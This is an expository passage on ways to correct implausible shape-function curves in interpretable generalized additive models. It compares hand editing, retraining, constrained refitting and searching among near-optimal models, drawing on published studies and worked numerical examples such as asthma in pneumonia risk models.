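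The participants worked on a model, trained on data from the lender LendingClub, that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. It had nine numerical and nine categorical features, and the researchers chose it because it takes no special expertise to understand. They suggested tasks such as looking for surprising patterns, making the credit-score curve monotone, smoothing a sudden drop for loans between $2,000 and $4,000, and removing the effect of an unverified income status. The participants could also edit freely, and they thought aloud while they worked.

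On a 7-point scale, volunteers gave the tool average ratings of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. Everyone gave the monotone and delete tools the top rating. These ratings are encouraging, but the tool's designers collected them from people who already used GAMs and had spent an hour with a practice model. The ratings don't show whether editing produces better models than retraining.

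Most interview participants already corrected odd curves, mainly through feature engineering, which means changing the set of features or how the data represent them. One worked with physicians and removed features whose curves looked wrong to them. At another participant's company, a legal compliance team inspected the model's behaviour and decided which features could stay. A third trained many models with different settings and kept the accurate ones that had the expected trends. Only one described routinely changing finished curves, using a program that smoothed them, made them monotone and removed the effects of missing values.

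The participant who trained many models was wary of GAM Changer and considered it more "objective" to retrain until a model learned the expected patterns. Another thought the tool was useful but worried that manual editing would let anyone "add whatever relationship they want".

### Whether retraining is more objective

This view has some merit, because a trained model has to fit the data reasonably well, whereas an editor can drag a curve anywhere. But the participant who kept the models with the expected trends also used an expert's opinion to decide the shape of the final curves, by choosing among models instead of drawing the curves directly.

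How much freedom this gives depends on how much equally good models can differ. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximated the set of all GAMs that fit a dataset almost as well as the best one. In the intensive-care data, they looked at a sudden dip in the P/F curve at about 330. The bin there held only 0.012% of the cases, so it can't be the one with 60% of the patients. Of 10,000 models they drew from the set, 7,012 had the dip, and some of the rest jumped upwards there instead. With so few patients in the bin, its score hardly affects how well a model fits, so the data barely constrain it.

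If a modeller drew five models at random from that set, the chance that at least one would have no dip is 1 − 0.7012⁵, or 83%. With ten models it is 97%. Ordinary retraining gives less variety, and Zhong and colleagues found that EBMs trained on different samples of the same data could be very similar. But a modeller can also switch to another algorithm. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that different ways of training GAMs can produce contradictory models that are equally accurate.

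Settings can also greatly change how much a model relies on a sensitive feature such as sex. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, searched for EBM settings that would predict high incomes accurately while keeping the rate of positive predictions similar for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and its importance score fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the ROC-AUC hardly changed, from 0.929 to 0.928. The researchers chose what kind of model they wanted through the goals of the search, without editing any curves.

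They did, however, write the preference into the search as a formula, which anyone can read and dispute. Someone who looks through twenty models and keeps the one with the nicest curves may leave no trace of the choice. The chosen model comes with working code and ordinary error bars, and readers can't tell from it that the other nineteen had a dip. A saved GAM Changer file at least lists the edits. Retraining is more objective than editing in one respect, because the data limit which curves the modeller can get. But this limit is weak where there are few cases, which is often where curves look wrong. To make the choice as visible as an edit, the modeller would have to record how many models they trained, what they rejected and why.

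### Time, uncertain results and side effects

Retraining takes longer than a direct edit. Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBMs took from 22 seconds to almost 8 minutes to train with default settings, and Mitchell and colleagues needed about 20 minutes. InterpretML's figure for 100 million cases is several hours. One run is usually bearable, but a search over 100 combinations of settings at 4 minutes each takes nearly seven hours. After every run that looks promising, someone has to check all the curves again, because any of them may have changed. Zhong and colleagues say this back-and-forth between experts and modellers is often "painful", partly because experts can't always say in advance what they want.

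The curve also may not change as intended. In *Smoothness over variable regions with outlier outcome values* (2024), an insurance modeller with the username eadains asked InterpretML's developers how to smooth out a dip in one curve and a jump in another, both caused by short stretches with unusually small or large outcome values. Paul Koch, one of the developers, suggested more smoothing rounds, different bins, monotone constraints and several other settings. He mentioned editing the model by hand only "as a last resort".

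The modeller tried some of these on a public dataset of French car insurance claims, where one enormous claim had produced a spike. Raising the smoothing rounds from 200 to 2,000 and then 4,000 smoothed the rest of the curve but didn't remove the spike. Setting aside 75% of the data to decide when to stop training removed it, but also made the feature's effect much smaller and changed the direction of the curve in that region. Another insurance modeller in the discussion had automated the search for good settings, which took "quite a few hours" on about 50,000 rows.

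The most successful fix in the discussion involved no retraining. eadains replaced the average of the submodels' curves with the median, so a few submodels with huge spikes could no longer pull the curve up. The spikes disappeared, and the prediction error on held-out data barely changed, from 49.92 to 49.87. Like a direct edit, this overwrites the scores of a finished model, but it applies a fixed rule to every curve, and anyone can run it again.

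Finding the cause of a wrong curve can be difficult too. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38, much like the filled-in P/F ratios. Only 4 of 11 users who explored the data with explanation tools, including GAM curves, mentioned a problem with missing values. A modeller who misses the cause may choose a repair that makes things worse. Chen and colleagues tried filling in the P/F ratios with two more sophisticated methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements. The true values were probably near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower ones. As a result, they lowered the predicted risk for truly sick patients across a wider range than the simple average had.

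For the enormous insurance claim, Koch mentioned one more setting, a higher minimum number of cases per leaf, but he thought an insurer might also want to edit the model. An insurer can't charge a customer a very high premium for having the same feature value as one unlucky driver, but a model that ignores such claims will underestimate rare disasters. He suggested asking experts where a claim like that could plausibly occur, since they might know this and a single case can't show it, and then editing the curve to spread the claim's weight over the whole range.

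## The case for stating the expert's knowledge as a constraint and refitting

Experts often know which way a curve should go without knowing how high it should be. The doctors in the pneumonia project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but nobody could say what its score should be. An expert who edits a curve by hand has to choose numbers anyway. With constrained refitting, the expert states only what they know, such as "risk never falls with age", and an algorithm finds the scores that best fit the data under that constraint.

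There is some evidence that experts know the general shape of a relationship better than its exact values. In *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2023) consulted power-industry specialists, who could generally describe the shape of the curve linking temperature to electricity demand, but not how much demand would change. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students write decision rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Help with choosing cut-off values was one of the students' most frequent requests, though this evidence is weaker because students are not experts.

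Directions are also easy to collect. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians whether an increase in each feature would raise or lower a patient's chance of survival after prostate cancer treatment if nothing else changed. The researchers then discussed the majority answers with a clinician on their team and settled on a direction for 9 of the model's 23 features, including age and several measures of cancer stage.

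A constraint can't supply knowledge that is missing from both the expert and the data. Suppose a hospital refits the pneumonia model with the constraint that asthma never lowers the risk. Without the constraint, the best fit would give asthma a lower score, so the best fit that satisfies it gives patients with and without asthma the same score. This is close to what Wang and colleagues got with the delete tool, and it doesn't show how much risk asthma would add without the extra care that asthma patients receive.

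### An interactive model of electricity demand

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba wanted to forecast electricity demand in extreme heat, when errors can cause blackouts and past examples are scarce. In summer, demand rises with temperature as people turn on their air conditioners. Between about 27 and 41 °C, each extra degree adds more demand than the one before. Above 41 °C, nearly every air conditioner is already running, so each extra degree adds less.

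In their tool, the user selects a range of a curve and chooses one of four conditions:

- **Increasing:** the curve never falls.
- **Decreasing:** the curve never rises.
- **Convex:** the slope never falls, as with demand between 27 and 41 °C.
- **Concave:** the slope never rises, as with demand above 41 °C.

The algorithm then looks for the curves that predict demand best under these conditions. Let yᵢ be the demand at time i, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and wᵢ the weight of that reading. For n readings and p features, it minimises

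w₁(y₁ − ŷ₁)² + w₂(y₂ − ŷ₂)² + … + wₙ(yₙ − ŷₙ)²

where ŷᵢ = f₁(xᵢ₁) + f₂(xᵢ₂) + … + fₚ(xᵢₚ), subject to the user's conditions on f₁ to fₚ.

GAM Changer's monotone tool also minimises a sum of squares, but the squares are of the differences between a single curve's new and old scores. Refitting under the constraint minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual demand, and it can change all the curves.

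The model learns in small steps like an EBM, but in each round the algorithm fits a line with a few bends to the remaining errors instead of a small tree. If the updated curve breaks a condition, the algorithm replaces it with a nearby curve that obeys. For an increasing curve it uses a shortcut, which the four made-up scores from the earlier table can illustrate:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
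|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Highest score so far, from the left | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score from here to the right | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The shortcut ignores how many cases are in each bin, but later rounds keep fitting the curve to the data and can move the 0.45 up or down. For a convex curve, the algorithm applies the same method to the differences between neighbouring scores. It then blends the corrected curve with the previous one. The result still meets the constraint because a blend of two increasing curves is also increasing, and the same holds for the other three conditions.

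The sloping lines matter for extreme heat. If the hottest day in the training data reached 38 °C, a model made of steps gives a 40 °C day the same score as a 38 °C day, whereas a line that keeps sloping upwards gives it a higher one.

On six public datasets, this model had lower errors than an EBM and two other GAMs. Its advantage over the EBM ranged from 0.3% on computer activity data to 77% on stock prices. No expert added any conditions, so these tests compare only slopes with steps. To make the models comparable, Yang and colleagues switched off the EBM's interaction terms and its averaging of submodels, so the EBM was not at its best.

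The electricity test used readings taken every 15 minutes in Henan province, from May to October of each year. The models were trained on data through June 2022 and tested on the following weeks, including 14 July, when the province's average surface temperature passed 40 °C. An error of 0.07 in the table means forecasts were typically off by about 7% of actual demand.

| Model | Error over the whole test period | Error on 14 July 2022 |
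|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.0878 | 0.0736 |
| Interactive GAM without user input | 0.0859 | 0.0723 |
| With more weight on similar hot days | – | 0.0520 |
| With the extra weight and a constraint | – | 0.0475 |

Most of the improvement came from the weights. The researchers clicked a button that doubles the weight of selected readings 16 times. If every click applied to the same days, those days ended up with 65,536 times their original weight. The model then followed the hot days closely, but as a side effect its temperature curve went wrong at the cool end. The researchers repaired this by requiring the curve to increase between 0 and 25 °C. Few readings on 14 July can have been below 25 °C, so the further gain that day probably came from changes elsewhere in the model.

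The final error is about 35% lower than the EBM's on the same day. (The paper's figure, 54% of the EBM's error, uses the EBM's error over the whole period.) An EBM can also give more weight to chosen cases, but nobody tried that here. With only one day of extreme heat in the test, the result is decent evidence for reweighting but weak evidence for constraints. Alibaba has nevertheless built the tool into its forecasting product, and several Chinese provinces use it.

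Yang and colleagues object to GAM Changer because editing one function leaves the others unchanged, which could increase the fitting error. Hot days, for example, are usually sunny too. Suppose a model adds 6 units of demand for high temperature and 4 for strong sunshine, and the total of 10 is correct. An editor who believes that heat alone adds 10 raises the temperature score to 10. The model now adds 14 units on a hot, sunny day, because the sunshine curve still adds 4. Refitting would lower the sunshine score to compensate, which is the same kind of adjustment that InterpretML's developers warn against.

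### Building the constraint into training

In Yang and colleagues' method, users see a trained model before they add conditions. Other methods impose the conditions from the start. Salvadé and Hillel (2026) argue in *ParamBoost* that this is better than reshaping a finished curve, because the algorithm can search for the best model among those that satisfy the conditions. Reshaping may reduce accuracy if the original curve violates the conditions badly. The conditions can also stop a model from fitting noise.

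In their main example, the researchers predict whether Londoners will walk, cycle, use public transport or drive, based on about 81,000 trips. They required every mode to become less attractive as its cost or travel time rises, and each extra minute to matter less on a long trip than on a short one. The data did not support the second assumption for bus and rail times, so they reversed it and made those two curves concave. The direction they had assumed was still right, which is a reason to constrain only the direction of an effect when its curvature is in doubt. A constraint that has been changed to fit the data is also no longer purely prior knowledge.

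Constraints seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. *dnamite* (2025) describes a software package for GAMs whose curves come from neural networks. Its example constrains the curves for age and two measures of a patient's consciousness. Vallon and colleagues imposed their nine directions on XGBoost, which accepts the same kind of constraint although it is not a GAM.

| Source | Constraints | Measure | Without | With |
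|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvadé and Hillel | Smoothness, direction and bend, and each mode's features affect only that mode | Prediction loss (lower is better) | 0.6734 | 0.6757 |
| *dnamite* | Direction, on selected features | ROC-AUC | 0.8521 | 0.8484 |
| Vallon and colleagues | Direction, on nine features | ROC-AUC | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The prostate cancer result is for models trained on 68,345 patients. Vallon and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on smaller samples, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constrained models were better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two performed about equally with larger samples. This makes sense, since knowing the direction of an effect helps most when there are too few cases to reveal it. However, the unconstrained models' odd bumps appeared at values with plenty of patients as well as at rare ones.

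Interaction terms make it less clear what a constraint should apply to. A lender may want the predicted probability of default never to rise as an applicant's credit history gets longer. If the length of that history appears in a heat map as well as in its own curve, the condition has to hold for the sum. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, found this hard to guarantee in an EBM, which fits the curves first and the heat maps afterwards. Their alternative, Monotone GAMI-Tree, works in four steps:

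1. Choose the pairs of features that matter most.
2. Train XGBoost with the monotone condition, allowing it to combine only those pairs.
3. Sort the scores from its thousands of small trees. A score that depends on one feature goes into that feature's curve, and a score that depends on two goes into a heat map.
4. Move any part of a heat map that really depends on one feature alone into that feature's curve.

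The result is a readable model whose total score is monotone, although its separate parts may not be. One of the researchers' simulations uses the function x + z + xz, where x and z lie between −1 and 1. The total never falls as x rises, because its slope in x, 1 + z, is never negative. The model splits this function into a curve for x, a curve for z and a heat map for xz. When z is −0.5, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 through the curve and subtracts 0.5 through the heat map. Someone looking only at the heat map would see a negative effect, although the total rises. With correlated features, even a single-feature curve can fall in places while the total keeps rising.

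An expert who asks for "never decreasing" must therefore decide whether they mean the curve or the total. InterpretML's `monotonize` function guarantees this only for the curve. The total seems the better choice for predicting what will happen to a person, but it is harder to check by eye.

In the simulation with interactions and a yes-or-no outcome, Monotone GAMI-Tree and an EBM both had a ROC-AUC of 0.725 on held-out data. The researchers had made the true function monotone, so the monotonicity constraint was correct. They warn that an incorrect constraint could reduce accuracy.

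### Searching among the models that fit well

All these methods give users what they ask for, even if it fits the data badly. Zhong and colleagues instead search their set of almost equally good models for the one closest to the user's request. They write that when a model is edited with GAM Changer, "there is no guarantee that the resulting model still performs well".

The method first finds the best model it can for a fixed set of bins, with loss L*. The loss combines prediction error with penalties for large scores and for each step in a curve. A model counts as good if its loss is at most a limit θ. In the main examples, θ is 1.01 × L*, or 1% above the best model's loss.

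There are infinitely many such models, so the researchers describe them with a formula. If a model has m scores, each possible model is a point in a space with m dimensions. Because the loss is shaped like a bowl, the good models form a single rounded region around the bottom, and an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) fits this region quite closely:

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of a model's scores, ω_c is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q describes how far the scores can move in each direction before the fit gets too bad. The algorithm first estimates Q from the curvature of the loss at its minimum, then enlarges the ellipsoid as far as it can while keeping nearly all of it inside the true region.

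A made-up model with two scores shows how this works. One score belongs to a bin with many patients and the other to a bin with few. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes from the central model, and suppose that the good models are those with

100d₁² + 4d₂² ≤ 1

The first score can change by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5. Suppose a user asks to raise both by 0.3. The left side comes to 9.36, so no good model has those scores. The method then minimises the squared distance from the request, (d₁ − 0.3)² + (d₂ − 0.3)², while staying within the ellipsoid. It raises the first score by about 0.08 and the second by about 0.27. The user gets nearly all of the requested change to the second score, which is based on few patients, but much less of the change to the first, which is based on many.

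In a real model, Q also captures the links between features, so one curve may be able to change a lot if a correlated feature's curve changes to compensate.

### The blood-pressure example

Zhong and colleagues tried this on data from 768 women, using a model that predicts diabetes. The blood-pressure curve mostly falls, but it jumps upwards at about 60. The researchers imagined three users who want to get rid of the jump:

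| Request | Does a good model meet it? | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Make the whole curve decreasing | Yes | A decreasing curve, with the part to the left of the jump raised |
| Raise the part on the left to meet the part on the right | No | The closest good model, which still has a small jump at 60 |
| Give both parts the same score | No | A curve that mostly follows the request but keeps a small step up |

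The jump can therefore be removed, but only in some ways. The user who asked for a decreasing curve specified no numbers, so the method could adjust every score in the model to meet the condition. The other two users drew specific curves, which fitted too badly. This is probably the best illustration of the argument for specifying a curve's general shape and fitting the numbers to the data.

When no good model meets a request, the user learns that the requested curve reduces accuracy by more than they agreed to accept, which they would not have learned by editing the curve directly. They may then decide that they were wrong about the curve, or look for a fault in the records. They may also have a good reason to insist on the curve. If a hospital asked for a zero asthma score and no good model had one, that would confirm only that the pattern is in the data, which the doctors already knew.

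Whether a request can be met also depends on the loss limit. In the diabetes data, models sampled from within 1% of the best loss had an average ROC-AUC of 0.818 on held-out data, compared with 0.819 for the best model. Raising the limit to 10% lowered the average only to 0.814, so a request that fails at 1% might succeed at 10% with little harm to predictions. In data on criminal reoffending, however, the same change lowered the average from 0.742 to 0.704, so no single percentage suits every problem. The ellipsoid is also slightly smaller than the true region, so the method can reject a few requests that a good model meets.

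The closest curve may also lack the property the user cared about. In another test, the researchers asked for a lower, steadily increasing curve for body mass index. The method returned a lower curve that didn't increase throughout, because it only minimises the distance to the requested curve. A user who needs an increasing curve should state that as a condition.

Speed is a practical advantage. Computing the ellipsoid took about 13 seconds for the diabetes data and six and a half minutes for the intensive-care data. After that, each request in the blood-pressure example took 0.04 seconds or less, so an expert could try dozens of ideas in one meeting. However, the method covers only GAMs without interaction terms, and the set of good models depends on the choice of bins.

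### Rating models and rewriting rules

Someone who can't state a condition may still recognise a good curve. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) built a system in which users only rate models. They trained EBMs with 92 combinations of settings to predict demand for rental bikes. The settings controlled which features to leave out, how many interaction terms and bins to use, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed had to be monotone. All 92 models explained at least 83% of the variation in demand.

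The user sees one model at a time and rates from 1 to 7 how helpful it is for understanding demand. The system converts each rating into a plus or a minus and updates its estimate of which settings this user likes. It usually picks the next model based on that estimate but sometimes tries something new. Ratings affect only which finished model the user sees next, not the curves in any model.

The researchers recruited 108 people with management experience. The system chose a final model for 53 of them based on their ratings and gave the other 55 a random one. The 53 ended up with 44 different models, which the researchers take as evidence that people need different things. But if the system had picked at random from the 92 models, those 53 people would have received about 40 different ones on average, so the count of 44 is very weak evidence. Many participants consistently liked or disliked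 a particular setting, which is better evidence that their needs differ.

Personalised models did not help people understand bike rental better than random ones did. Participants wrote five insights each, which the researchers scored out of 6. The average was 1.82 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, a difference well within chance. The participants were not experts on bike rental, and they rated how helpful a model seemed, not whether its curves were true. The study therefore provides little evidence about correcting a faulty curve.

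In *Editable XAI*, the user's knowledge has a much more direct effect. The system, CoExplain, works with decision trees instead of shape functions. A user writes or edits a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a person is over 40, and the software converts it into a neural network with the same structure. Retraining then improves the network in one of two ways. The cautious option changes only the cut-off values, and the user can lock any value they are sure of. The bolder option can also add, remove and rearrange tests. It minimises

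prediction error + λ₁ × (disagreement with the user's predictions) + λ₂ × (difference from the user's tree)

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. After retraining, the software converts the network back into a tree, and the user can accept all, part or none of it.

This constraint is softer than the ones above because a penalty only discourages departures from the user's rules, whereas a monotone condition holds whatever the data look like. One participant complained that the retrained tree had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from a model of house prices.

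Chen, Bai and colleagues tested the system with 43 people from a university, using the same three prediction tasks as before. They split each dataset into two differing parts, trained the original model on one, and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other, so that the model and the participants started with different knowledge. Some participants could only read the model's rules, some edited them by hand, and some used CoExplain.

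| | Read only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing time | – | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

CoExplain did better than hand editing on both kinds of data and took less than half the time, as one would expect if people are better at choosing the form of a rule than its numbers. The accuracy figures for the guideline's data are uncertain, because the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. CoExplain's trees were also about twice as far from the guideline as the hand-edited ones. Participants accepted about 90% of the changes it suggested, and one said they hadn't insisted on their own structure because they thought the AI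 would produce a better one.

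## What a correction does to the rest of the model

A direct edit to one curve leaves all the others unchanged. Yang and colleagues object to GAM Changer for this reason, and InterpretML's developers recommend direct edits for the same reason. A model with two features is enough to show when each side is right.

### Asthma and a related drug

Suppose a hospital predicts risk from two yes-or-no features, asthma (A) and a drug that doctors often prescribe for it (D). With made-up numbers, the fitted model is

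score = b₀ − 1.0A + 0.2D

The two features are correlated. Of the patients on the drug, 70% have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. The difference, 0.6, is the slope in a regression of asthma on the drug, so on average A = 0.1 + 0.6D.

If a modeller drops asthma and retrains, the new model can only use this average in place of A:

score = b₀ − 1.0(0.1 + 0.6D) + 0.2D = (b₀ − 0.1) − 0.4D

Removing asthma and retraining the model changes the drug's score from 0.2 to 0.2 + (−1.0)(0.6) = −0.4, so the drug now appears protective. Setting the asthma score to zero by hand leaves the drug's score at 0.2.

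For constrained refitting, suppose that an expert fixes the asthma score at some value c and refits. The model can no longer express the remaining −1.0 − c of asthma's effect, and 0.6 of that passes to the drug:

drug's new score = 0.2 + (−1.0 − c)(0.6)

With c = 0 this is −0.4 again, so fixing asthma's score at zero and refitting gives the same model as dropping asthma. Requiring that asthma never lowers the risk also gives that model. If a doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous fixes its score at 0.5, the drug's score falls to −0.7. Raising the asthma score further makes the drug appear even more protective.

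The table gives each kind of patient's score relative to b₀:

| Patient | Original model | Asthma set to zero by hand | Asthma dropped and model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Asthma only | −1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Drug only | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Asthma and drug | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

After retraining, patients who have asthma and take the drug still get most of their original reduction in predicted risk. Patients who take the drug for some other reason are worse off, because the model used to rate them as slightly risky and now rates them as safe.

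The arithmetic is exact for least squares and approximate for a yes-or-no outcome, where correlated features still take over much of the effect.

### When the recorded outcomes are right

In the pneumonia data, the flaw is in the outcomes. Patients with asthma died less often, at least in part because they got faster care. If an expert blocks the asthma score and then refits, the algorithm still fits the model to the same deaths, using whichever feature can best replace that score, so refitting works against the correction.

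Now suppose that the outcomes are right, asthma has no effect, and the −1.0 came from chance in a small dataset. The drug's score of 0.2 is then wrong too. Training fits the two scores together, so making the asthma score 1.0 too low made the drug's score 0.6 too high. Holding the asthma score at zero and refitting gives the drug −0.4, which is the better estimate. Editing only the asthma score leaves the error in the drug's score.

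Refitting with a correct constraint also makes the remaining estimates more precise. If a fifth of the patients take the drug, fixing the asthma score at its correct value reduces the standard error of the drug's score by about 18%. This reduction matters in a small dataset but hardly at all in a very large one.

This settles most of the disagreement between Yang's group and Wang's, since each built a tool that suits its own problem. Electricity meters record demand correctly, but there are few very hot days, so it makes sense to let the other curves adjust. The doctors working on pneumonia had plenty of patients with asthma, but couldn't trust those patients' deaths as a guide to what would happen without the usual care.

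Refitting the rest of the model after an edit often makes little difference. Only about 0.56% of the pneumonia patients were over 100. Suppose they included 0.8% of the women and 0.3% of the men. If an expert raises the score for ages above 100 by 0.4 and refits, women's scores fall relative to men's by only about 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002. Refitting matters when the edit affects many patients and the edited feature is closely correlated with another.

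### Monotone constraints during training

InterpretML's users and developers argued about the same question for years. In *Monotone models*, a user named Garve asked for monotone constraints during training and called changing the model afterwards "kind of hacky". Garve argued that correlated features cause trouble anyway, so users should deal with them. To demonstrate this, Garve trained an EBM on 10,000 artificial cases in which one column appeared twice. The model gave each copy half the importance of another feature with the same true effect.

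Caruana used a similar example to argue the other side. Suppose that the data contain two copies of a feature, nobody has noticed, and a modeller constrains only one. The algorithm can then use the other copy to undo the constraint. Here is what happens to a dip of 0.4 that the two copies share equally:

| Correction | Dip in copy 1 | Dip in copy 2 | Dip in the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
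| Edit copy 1 by hand | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constrain copy 1 and retrain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drop copy 1 and retrain | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Edit both by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hand edit removes half the dip, while constraining or dropping one copy removes none of it. Real features are rarely exact copies, so actual results will be less extreme.

Another user, JoshuaC3, replied that modellers should routinely check for correlated features, and that an expert who sets constraints ought to know which features move together. In this user's work, the physics of the system determined the direction of every effect. Caruana agreed that training under constraints is best when every feature must be monotone, as was the case for one user in a regulated industry. If the modeller constrains both copies of a feature, neither can undo the constraint on the other.

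InterpretML now supports both editing a finished model and constraining a feature to be monotone during training. Its developers recommend editing, with two exceptions. The first is when the modeller is certain that the underlying relationship is monotone, as in some physical systems. This fits the two-feature example, since a constraint known to be true should improve the other curves as well. The second is investigation, where constraining a feature is useful because the curves that change after refitting are probably the ones that can take over its effect.

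### Keeping a sensitive feature until prediction time

Economists encountered this problem in models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. The law may forbid using race or sex, but *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) warns that a model can in effect reconstruct them from neutral features.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends testing for such stand-ins by fitting a regression without the protected feature, adding the feature, and checking whether the other coefficients change. In the hospital example, the drug's score is −0.4 without asthma in the model and +0.2 with it. The shift of 0.6 shows how much of asthma's effect was included in the drug's score when asthma was left out.

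Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose keeping the sensitive feature during training so that the other features don't act as proxies for it. When the model makes predictions, it uses the population average of the sensitive feature for everyone, so the feature no longer distinguishes between people. They tested this on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers, and conclude that it can remove the proxy effects while predicting better than a model that bans all the contentious features.

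In the hospital example, if a fifth of the patients take the drug, 22% of all patients have asthma. Everyone would then get a score of −0.22 for asthma, and the drug would keep its score of 0.2. Deleting a whole curve from a GAM has the same effect, because each curve averages zero. Caruana's advice to train with race or gender and remove its effect later is essentially Pope and Sydnor's method.

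Changing the score only for patients with asthma raises the average prediction. Going from −1.0 to 0 for 22% of patients adds 0.22 to the average score. That may be right for a hospital deciding whom to send home, since the recorded deaths understate the risk, but an insurer whose total premiums have to match its total claims would want the average to stay the same. InterpretML's `monotonize` function keeps the average on the training data unchanged by default, but someone who overwrites scores by hand also has to adjust the constant to get the same result.

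IZA World of Labor (2021), discussing systems that profile job seekers, notes that replacing a feature with its average reduces the model's predictive power. It also reports that some governments have made it unlawful to include gender, age or ethnicity in such a model, so the method can't be used there. The method also works only if training has separated the sensitive feature's effect from the effects of the other features.

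### When training has already spread the effect

Least squares could give the drug a score of its own because some patients have asthma without taking the drug and others take it without having asthma. An EBM stops training when its predictions on the cases set aside stop improving, which may happen before it has completely separated the two effects. Suppose the asthma score has reached only −0.5 by then. The formula above gives the best score for the drug as 0.2 + (−1.0 + 0.5)(0.6) = −0.1. If someone then deletes the asthma score, the drug still looks slightly protective, and the asthma plot doesn't show this.

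A training algorithm that favors a few strong features can hide even more. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary EBM, which improved each feature's curve in turn, with a version that always improved the most useful feature next. Both were trained to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. They were about equally accurate (ROC-AUC 0.743 for the ordinary EBM and 0.745 for the other), but the ordinary EBM had clear effects for race and gender, while the other version's curves for them were almost flat. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model may have learned the racial bias through correlated features, such as postcode. An editor checking the race plot would find nothing to correct, even if the model had learned that bias.

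This has become more relevant since 2024, when InterpretML changed its default training to take ten steps on the most useful feature for every step in strict rotation. Chang and colleagues tested the two extremes, so it is unclear how much a current EBM hides, but its curves for weak features may well be flatter than before. A modeller who plans to inspect or edit a model can set `greedy_ratio` to 0 to restore the rotation.

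Chang and colleagues also retrained the ordinary EBM without race or without sex. The correlated features replaced the missing one fairly well for most people but less well for small groups. In income data on 32,561 people, dropping race raised the prediction loss by 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the "Indian/Eskimo" category. Dropping sex raised it by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The reoffending data show some similar differences, but they include only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, too few to support a conclusion.

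### Curves that cancel each other out

Correlated features can also have large effects that mostly cancel. This is a form of what statisticians call concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c₀ and functions g₁ to gₚ, not all zero, such that for every case in the data

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

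Adding these functions to the model's curves would change the plots but none of the predictions on those data, so the data could not show which version was right. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) say in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that there is then no unique additive explanation.

An editor who corrects only one of two curves that offset each other can make the model's predictions worse. Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models, GAMs whose curves come from neural networks, to predict house prices in California. The curves for the number of households and the population of a district largely cancelled each other out. Suppose that one district gets +0.8 for households and −0.7 for population, which together add only 0.1. If an expert decides that 0.8 is implausibly large and sets it to zero, the district is left with −0.7 and its prediction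 becomes much worse.

Checking the features for correlation, as JoshuaC3 suggested, can miss the problem. In one of Siems and colleagues' tests, the first feature was a random number z, equally likely to be positive or negative, and the second was its absolute value |z|. These features have zero correlation. But the target was also |z|, which a model can get from the second feature directly or from the first by bending its curve into a V. In the trained model, the scores from the two curves had a correlation of 0.92. Checking the curves' scores for correlation is therefore safer than checking the raw features, and it is easy to do before an edit because every case has a score from every curve.

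Siems and colleagues go further and discourage such correlations during training. Their method minimises

prediction loss + λ × (average absolute correlation between the scores of each pair of curves)

On the California data, a moderate λ reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made both the household and the population effects small. The average test error over 60 training runs rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. The researchers consider this a good trade-off, but a 10% larger error is a lot to accept if the only aim is to make editing easier. The method also needs curves that can be trained by gradient descent, as in a neural network, so it doesn't apply directly to an EBM's boosted trees.

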